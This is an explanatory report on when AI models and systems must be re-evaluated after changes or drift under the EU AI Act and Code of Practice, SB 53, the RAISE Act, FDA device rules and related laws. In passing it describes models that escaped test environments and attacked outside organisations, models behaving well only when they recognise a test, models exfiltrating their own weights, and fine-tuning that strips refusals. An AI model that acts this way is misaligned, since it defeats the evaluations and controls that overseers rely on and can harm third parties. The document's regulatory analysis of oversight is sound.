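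The duty to assess systemic risks lasts for the model's whole life, so a provider can't avoid it by arguing that an update was too small to create a new model. The Commission expects providers to combine constant measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". The guidelines don't specify how long the intervals are or which decisions count as key.

It can still be hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, for instance when a provider merges two models or trains one on another's outputs. The Commission gives this difficulty as the reason for its broad definition.

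The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It has promised to review them as technology and the market change. At the start of May 2026, the version of 18 July 2025 was still the only one on its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

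### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test for this is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the maker of the screening agent fine-tunes a model that has 200 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

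- **Original training:** 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- **Threshold:** one-third of that, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **Fine-tuning on 100,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each:** 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The fine-tuning uses one 50,000th of the threshold. The company would need five billion applications to reach it. The Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. In the guidelines, it accepts that few modifications currently reach it. It describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

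If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't. For the largest models, this is stricter than the threshold based on the original's compute. In the example, a modification that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would make the company a provider only if it neither knew nor could estimate the original figure.

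A modifier that becomes a provider has documentation duties that cover only its modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the risk assessment. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

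### What a compute threshold misses

The Commission prefers to use compute because it is fairly easy to estimate, but admits that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Small amounts of training can have large effects. After Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned one model on bad medical advice, it almost stopped recommending immediate help in urgent cases, and the fine-tuning must have taken a tiny fraction of the original compute. Training that removes a model's refusals can take similarly little compute and could significantly change the systemic risk.

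The guidelines' principle concerns significant changes in the model, but their indicator measures the training compute used to make the change. A modification far below the one-third threshold could still change the model significantly, yet the *General FAQ* treats that threshold as the test itself. Comparing the abilities or answers of the original and modified models, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, would be closer to the principle, although nobody has yet set a threshold for such a comparison.

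Changing an agent's instructions, tools or memory uses no training compute. In July 2025, xAI drastically changed Grok's behaviour by accidentally restoring old instructions. The notes that a screening agent writes for itself can also change its behaviour drastically, but more slowly. Because the one-third criterion counts only training compute, a company could give a model new tools, a persistent memory and different instructions without becoming its provider.

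The Act instead treats that company as the provider of a system. If the system is high-risk, the rules on substantial modifications will apply to the company from December 2027. If it is an ordinary office agent, the company may have no duty to re-evaluate it. In that case, only the model's provider has a duty to consider how such agents behave, and only if the model has systemic risk.

### What triggers a new evaluation under the Code of Practice

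The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules on re-evaluating these models. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

Signatories write two main documents. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risks across its models. The Model Report explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

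1. One of the conditions that the provider listed in the report has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it has access to have changed materially or will do so, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
3. People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems.
4. The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
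5. New evidence suggests that the earlier evaluations were materially inaccurate.

A provider that updates the report must carry out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

These triggers largely avoid the dispute over whether unplanned drift is a modification. The second example covers tendencies that "have changed", and its illustrations, though all deliberate changes, are not exhaustive. The Code also sets a special deadline for deliberate changes, which would be unnecessary if only deliberate changes counted. The fifth trigger can apply even when the model has not changed. If researchers discovered that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its provider would have to reconsider even honestly obtained results.

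The third trigger could apply to agents. If thousands of customers gave a model persistent memory, the model's use would have changed materially, even though each customer had changed only its own scaffold. The provider would then have to consider whether its earlier explanation still held.

| Event | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point that the provider has set in its Framework | Lighter evaluation, which may be automated | At that point |
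| A deliberate change that undermines the explanation | Full assessment and updated report | Before releasing the change |
| Any other ground for an update | Full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time |
| Six months since the last report, for a provider's most capable models | Full assessment and updated report | Every six months |
| Twelve months after release, or earlier doubts about the Framework | Review of the Framework | Every 12 months or sooner |

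The provider must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of approving it. If the Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report without delay.

Suppose a provider releases a leading model in February and wants to let it operate a web browser from April. If the new tool undermines the February explanation, the provider must finish a full assessment before any customer gets the tool. If the model instead becomes more deceptive for unknown reasons, the provider has a "reasonable" time to act after it discovers the change. The distinction is sensible because a company can postpone an update but not drift that has already happened, although the wording leaves room for delay.

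The six-month rule helps catch changes that nobody noticed, but it has exceptions. The provider can skip the report if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access "have not changed" since the last report. A provider can hardly know that a model's tendencies are the same without testing them, so it should at least repeat some of its old evaluations before relying on the second exception.

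All these triggers concern systemic risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers must consider others, including discrimination, but these count as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. A rise in one screening agent's wrongful rejections from 2% to 3% would clearly not qualify, and the faults that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026 probably wouldn't either.

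### Relief for similar models

A provider has less to do if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, and the provider must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different risk scenario.
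- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in tools or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

If a model meets these conditions for every systemic risk that the provider has identified, the provider doesn't have to send six-monthly reports, publish summaries of its Model Report or give outside evaluators access for monitoring. It still has to update the Model Report if something undermines its explanation.

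The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause" that helps keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. The clause saves work on models that add little risk. But benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, so they may miss drift that doesn't make a model more capable. The condition about known differences also covers a model's tendencies, but a provider will not know of differences it has not looked for.

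Small increases in capability could also add up. The conditions do not appear to stop a provider from assessing each model and then using it as the reference for the next. Each step might look minor even if the last model were much more capable than the first. The provider could avoid this by comparing every model with the same reference, just as the maker of the screening agent should keep comparing new versions with the original baseline.

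### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, providers must gather information on whether a model's risks are still acceptable and whether its report needs an update. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, searches of public forums and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. Providers can also examine the model's reasoning that users don't see.

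A provider that sells products built on its own model must monitor the model within those products. For example, a company that offers a coding agent must study the model with the agent's real tools and memory. It has no such duty for an agent that a customer builds, where it may see only the requests that reach its servers. If the customer runs the model on its own computers, the provider may see nothing.

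Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI Office discussed Measure 3.5 with signatories in July. The Office explained that data on how people use a model, and how it behaves during use, can complement pre-release tests. Such data is especially relevant to drift, which those tests cannot show.

Providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, its reasoning if available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Providers can't use the evaluators' tests to train their models without permission, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Outside evaluators may therefore detect a change that the provider has missed, if they repeat their tests over time.

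The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents resemble those for high-risk systems. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. After the first report, the provider sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Enforcement so far

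The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the responsible unit started with 36 people. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its powers later in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

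Two incidents from the summer have become the main test of when a model must be evaluated again. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had already received documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient.

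Uuk described the questions in more detail on 24 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were new questions or part of the October requests.

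The question about changed risk assessments is close to one about re-evaluation, because a serious incident is one of the Code's grounds for updating a Model Report. But the incidents did not involve drift in a product customers were using, so a decision on them might not clarify how the triggers apply to drift.

Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

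The guidelines offer some support for the Commission, because they treat a model's lifecycle as beginning at pre-training rather than at release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. An argument based on that exclusion would be weaker for a model already on sale, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship.

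Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will depend heavily on what providers choose to report. Uuk's newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself. This reliance on providers is a particular problem for the re-evaluation triggers, most of which depend on whether the provider has grounds to believe that something has changed.

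### California and New York

Two US states have laws that apply when a company releases a modified frontier model. They are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

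| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Trigger | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The same |
| Duty | Publish a transparency report by the time of deployment | The same |
| Meaning of "substantially modified" | No definition | Apparently no definition |
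| Who can clarify the law | The legislature, on the advice of a state department | A new state office, by making rules |

The threshold in both state laws is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but neither state law would cover it. New York's law would also not cover the maker of the screening agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

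Neither law requires every developer to repeat its safety tests after a modification. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 requires the transparency report to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A small developer could update most of these without running any tests.

Large developers, which in California are those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses those risks when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it revisits and updates the framework (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments in the transparency report. Whether a modified model gets new tests therefore depends largely on what the company has promised in its framework.

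SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. The public can then hold each company to its stated criteria, but two companies can treat the same change differently. One might count any new training, and another only a large rise in benchmark scores. Early drafts would have let California's Attorney General refine the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new office might be able to settle the question sooner because it can make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

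According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition therefore excludes biased hiring, however widespread it is.

Unplanned drift is unlikely to trigger a new report in either state. The duty arises when a developer deploys a "version" of a model, which suggests a deliberate release. A model that behaves differently because of its users, its memory or a server fault is still the same version. A new set of standing instructions is harder to classify, since the developer releases it but doesn't change the model's parameters.

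The future of both laws also depends on the federal government. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot itself repeal a state law, so developers must comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

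## How do medical-device rules let a system change?

California and New York let developers decide when they have modified a model enough to need a new report. A US medical-device manufacturer, by contrast, can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a change before making it. Most of the FDA's experience with these advance approvals involves narrow tools, such as software that reads scans.

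### When a change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already lawfully on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and new kinds of device with no predicate can use the De Novo route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of AI devices authorised since 1995 at about 1,450.

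After clearance, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect" the device's safety or effectiveness. The word "could" avoids the AI Act's inconsistency about how likely an effect has to be. The US test also isn't limited to harmful effects, so an update that makes a device much more accurate may need a submission too. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether to submit, and even if it decides not to, it must review, approve and document the change under its quality system.

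A company that retrains its software four times a year might therefore need four submissions a year. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without another submission. FDA proposed these plans in April 2019 and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, although the first ones appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The AI Act's exception for predetermined changes is similar, but the provider of a job-screening agent would assess its own plan.

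### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as FDA's 2024 version, which explains them in detail:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans and the performance the changed device must achieve. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the manufacturer should state how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply everywhere or only at some sites. All of them must stay within the intended use.
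- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the planned changes, and how the tests in the protocol keep those risks under control.

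The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan has to follow that plan. If the manufacturer releases a new version that misses a pass mark, it has deviated from the plan and has probably skipped a required submission. The device would then generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows FDA to seize it or seek an injunction.

The law also limits how far small changes can add up. Suppose a device has had eight updates under its plan, and another company wants to use it as the predicate for a new product. That company must compare its product with the version FDA originally authorised, not with the eighth update. The updated version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later submission. This is much like comparing each version of the screening agent with the baseline from its last full assessment. However, the rule applies only to new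 submissions, and the safeguard for the eight updates themselves is the pass marks in the protocol.

### Retraining an image classifier

Suppose a company sells software that examines dermatologists' photographs and flags possible melanomas. FDA cleared it with a sensitivity (the share of melanomas it flags) of 92% and a specificity (the share of harmless lesions it leaves unflagged) of 80%. The plan lets the company retrain the software twice a year on new photographs from dermatology clinics. Each new version must reach a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 78% on a separate set of clinic photographs of 200 melanomas and 800 harmless lesions.

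| Change | Sensitivity | Specificity | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new clinic photographs | 186 of 200 (93%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | Yes |
| The same retraining with a different result | 190 of 200 (95%) | 608 of 800 (76%) | No, the specificity is too low |
| Retraining so that patients can use it with their phones | 188 of 200 (94%) | 656 of 800 (82%) | No, the plan doesn't list this change |

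Some doctors might prefer the version with 95% sensitivity. Among 10,000 lesions, 200 of them melanomas, it would find 4 more melanomas than the 93% version but raise 392 more false alarms. The FDA has not agreed to that trade-off, so the company must retrain the software again or ask for a new authorisation.

The phone version beats the original on both measures, but only on clinic photographs. Patients may take worse pictures, and they are less able than a dermatologist to recognise a wrong answer. Giving the software to patients probably also changes its intended use. If so, the company could not have included this change in the plan.

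A version that isn't good enough can still pass the test by chance. If its true sensitivity is 88%, it has about a 23% chance of flagging at least 180 of the 200 melanomas and passing that part of the test. If the company keeps retraining until a version passes, the risk of releasing a bad one grows. A stricter protocol could require the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 90%. The version with 93% would then fail, because its interval runs from about 89% to 96%. To pass with the same sensitivity, it would need a test with about 400 melanomas.

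*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a real plan with similar limits. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same overall requirements for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also checked that the retrained version was not meaningfully worse than the prior one for particular groups of patients. The fixed overall limits prevent a gradual decline in overall performance across many updates, but performance for a particular group could still decline gradually if each version were compared only with its predecessor.

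### Plans in practice

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The share is probably lower among all the roughly 1,450 AI devices FDA has authorised, because it authorised many of them before these plans existed. The count also doesn't show how many manufacturers have used their plans.

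There is much less evidence on how devices perform after authorisation. The Fibresolve study describes checks that the update had to pass before release, not its later performance in hospitals. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on EU law, notes that a model that never changes can gradually lose accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change. Avoiding updates therefore doesn't guarantee that a device will stay accurate.

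Outside researchers often lack a baseline for detecting such a decline. Of the public summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 26 (15.5%) reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 (43.5%) reported their sex. If researchers found today that a device worked poorly for Black patients, and its summary had left out race and ethnicity, they might be unable to tell from the summary whether the device had got worse or had always worked poorly for them.

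### The 2025 request for comment and what followed

On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wanted practical methods for "identifying and managing performance drift", such as detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also asked what should trigger closer monitoring and how manufacturers should respond, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

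In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Among other things, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how this might work. Tests before release would provide a baseline, and the manufacturer would repeat them periodically and after changes. The manufacturer would also monitor for drift, and independent clinicians would review samples of the device's real outputs.

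Repeating tests at regular intervals would fill a gap in the current rules. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative system may drift without a design change. Similarly, the rule on new submissions requires authorisation before the manufacturer implements a change, which makes little sense for drift that has already happened. US law therefore seems closer to the act reading of the AI Act, under which a change counts only if someone makes it. A manufacturer still has to report serious problems and correct defects, whatever caused them.

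Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. FDA's device centre has previously suggested relying more on post-release data, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports the idea, arguing that a pre-release study captures only one version of a device and one group of patients. Innolitics, a consultancy that develops such devices for clients, has also proposed testing the devices every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. Its clients would save money if they needed less evidence before release, but patients would bear the risk of any fault that the monitoring took time to find.

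FDA received more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have issued draft guidance based on them.

### The European approach

The main EU guidance on significant software changes, MDCG 2020-3, comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of experts from national authorities. It covers a narrower question than FDA's rule. During the transition to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers may keep selling certain devices certified under older laws, but only if they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. The guidance generally treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic function as significant, but not a security patch or a minor bug fix. The manufacturer of the melanoma software could therefore lose the right to sell it under the old certificate by retraining it,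 even if its accuracy hardly changed.

This closely resembles the AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin to apply. Authorities might therefore consult the device guidance on which design changes are significant, although it does not bind them when they apply the AI Act.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that updating an AI device may currently require a new conformity assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to stop changing the model once it is on sale. The reform would introduce predetermined change control plans, but only for changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. The paper warns that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate changes that early. Other countries may also adopt such plans, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles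 for regulators that want to use them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### A conversational insulin device with a plan

At least one device with a language model, UpDoc, has an authorised plan. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2025). Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the company calls it the first FDA-cleared agentic platform with language models that talk to patients.

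The device is less independent than that description suggests. A healthcare provider sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The dosing software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a conversational component called the UpDoc Agent but never uses the term "language model".

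The summary refers to six categories of planned change but lists only five:

- Different default values or clinical definitions, such as the target range for blood glucose
- New insulin products and updated dose ranges for them
- New dosing features, such as counting the carbohydrates in a meal
- Changes to the interface, including new languages
- New ways of entering data, such as a connection to another glucose monitor

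Some of these changes are considerable, so a plan can cover more than minor maintenance. But every update must pass all the automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

The listed changes don't include replacing the language model, giving it new instructions or adding a memory that it writes itself. To switch models, UpDoc's maker would have to apply the ordinary test of whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It could, even though the model doesn't calculate doses. If a new model recorded a spoken glucose reading of 115 as 150, the software would apply the doctor's rules to the wrong number.

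### Could a plan cover an open-ended agent?

FDA's guidance allows plans for devices that update their own models automatically, but FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device as of late 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. The guidance's examples are narrow tools, such as software that checks the position of a feeding tube on an X-ray. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify fully in advance.

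Suppose a hospital agent arranges care after surgery and keeps notes on what worked for earlier patients. A plan could list the subjects the agent may take notes on. But the protocol would require the manufacturer to test changes before they take effect, and a new note can affect the next patient. The manufacturer could hold back new notes until a copy of the agent had passed the tests with them. If 50 hospitals each had their own notes and the manufacturer tested them weekly, it would run 2,600 rounds of tests a year. That might be possible with automated tests, but it would be much harder if doctors had to judge the answers.

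A plan could name the tools an agent may use and the tests a new version of each must pass, but it could not cover a tool that the agent finds or writes later, because nobody can test that tool in advance. The manufacturer would have to block such tools or seek a new authorisation for each one that could significantly affect safety.

Updates by the company that supplies the model are also hard to plan for. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect them. FDA is also considering a voluntary file in which suppliers could give it confidential information about a model. Hall Render explains that the file might include a commitment to announce updates but would not authorise the model for any medical use. According to Innolitics, FDA acknowledges that suppliers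 have little incentive to disclose such information.

A plan might suit agents better if it focused more on how they must behave after any change than on listing every change. FDA's discussion paper leans towards this approach. Innolitics reports that the proposed tests check, among other things, whether agents plan within safe limits, recognise tool errors and involve a person before taking an irreversible step. Other tests cover repeated runs and long conversations, in which a device may move beyond its approved scope.

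The melanoma software's limits already work partly like this, because they apply to its results however retraining changes its parameters. Two percentages cover most of what matters about a classifier that only flags lesions, but an agent that books appointments, contacts patients and changes prescriptions can fail in many more ways, including some that affect other systems, as in CERRE's hospital example. The agent's manufacturer would need a pass mark for each important kind of failure.

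## Which other laws attach duties to a changed system?

The medical-device rules deal mostly with changes that a manufacturer plans. Several other laws also attach consequences to changes in a system after release, but they differ on whether the change must be deliberate. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for software and connected devices. The EU's Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a product causes harm. Colorado passed an act on AI and discrimination in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. US bank regulators publish guidance on the statistical models that banks use.

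| Rules | What triggers a duty | Must a change be deliberate? | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects cybersecurity compliance or alters the intended purpose | Probably | Whoever makes the change | A new conformity assessment, without repeating unaffected tests |
| Product Liability Directive | A defect that causes harm | No | The manufacturer | Pay compensation |
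| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | A change that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | Yes | The deployer | A new impact assessment within 90 days |
| Colorado's new law, from 2027 | An adverse decision about a person | No | Mainly the business using the system | Explain the decision, correct data and offer human review |
| US bank guidance | A model that no longer performs as expected | No | The bank | Consider adjusting or rebuilding the model |

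### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, meet a list of essential requirements and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for job-screening agents, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents have applied since 11 September 2026.

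The Act covers software that users run on their own machines. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, software that runs remotely usually falls outside it. The Act would therefore cover a coding agent that programmers install on their laptops, but it may not cover a screening agent that employers use through a website.

Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose. This is close to the AI Act's definition but has no exception for changes the provider foresaw or planned. The Commission's guidance adds a similar exception for new functions whose risks the manufacturer has already assessed and dealt with.

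The final guidance of July 2026 is not binding. A draft the European Commission published in March gives two examples of how much depends on the original risk assessment. In the first, a dashboard displays data from factory machines but cannot control them. A new version can adjust the machines and restart them after a fault. The manufacturer had not foreseen this, so the update is a substantial modification.

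In the second example, a monitoring system is sold with automatic controls built in but switched off. The manufacturer has already assessed the risks of switching them on and designed safeguards, such as letting an operator override them. A later update that activates the controls and safeguards is not a substantial modification. The product in the first example also ends up controlling machines, but its manufacturer had not done this work in advance.

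A small update can also be a substantial modification. In the draft, adding a "remember me" option to an application is one, because the manufacturer had not considered that someone might steal the stored login. Security patches generally don't count, since their main purpose is to reduce risk. But under the preamble to the Act, which Prighter's *Recital 39* reproduces, releasing a new feature together with a patch doesn't exempt the feature from the rule.

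Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a product and sells the result becomes its manufacturer. Orrick reports that they don't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for anything the modification leaves unaffected. For products sold before the Act's main duties begin, a substantial modification doesn't oblige anyone to bring the whole product into compliance. Companies therefore have less reason to keep an old design unchanged than under the AI Act, where a significant design change brings an older system under the high-risk rules.

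It is less clear whether drift counts. Suppose the coding agent has persistent memory and starts saving passwords in its notes. This creates much the same risk as the "remember me" option, but nobody added a feature. The definition refers only to "a change", as the AI Act's does, which could include drift. However, the draft guidance is for manufacturers "who make changes to their own products", and its examples of software updates are all deliberate. The AI Act's exemption for automatic learning is one of the better reasons to think that unplanned changes can count under that Act, but this definition has no such exemption.

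The manufacturer would have to deal with the passwords whether or not the change was substantial, because it must always keep its risk assessment and technical documentation up to date. It must also test the product regularly throughout the support period, which normally lasts at least five years. According to Orrick, the manufacturer cannot just repeat the same tests and must review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different ones. A manufacturer that tested only fresh copies of the agent, with empty notes, might never find the passwords.

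The same change can have different results under the two Acts. If retraining makes an installed screening agent reject more applicants over fifty, its compliance with the AI Act is in doubt, but its cybersecurity is probably unaffected. The Commission has indicated that it may publish guidance on how the two Acts interact.

### The Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not at fault, but it doesn't require anyone to test a product again. The new version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 to 8 December. Older products generally stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

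The new directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, so it can cover agents that the Cyber Resilience Act does not. But people can claim compensation under it only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves, so an applicant whom the screening agent wrongly rejects would normally have to rely on other law.

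Suppose instead that a company sells an agent that controls a home's heating. The agent keeps notes about its owner, who often complains about the bills. Two winters later it turns the heating off during a frost while the owner is away, and a burst pipe causes €8,000 of damage. Nobody has updated the agent. A claim might proceed as follows:

1. **The owner asks for evidence.** If the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant material, such as the agent's logs and notes. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
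2. **The owner argues that the agent was defective.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.
3. **The company argues that the agent was safe on the day of sale.** Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. They can't if the defect is due to software within their control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.
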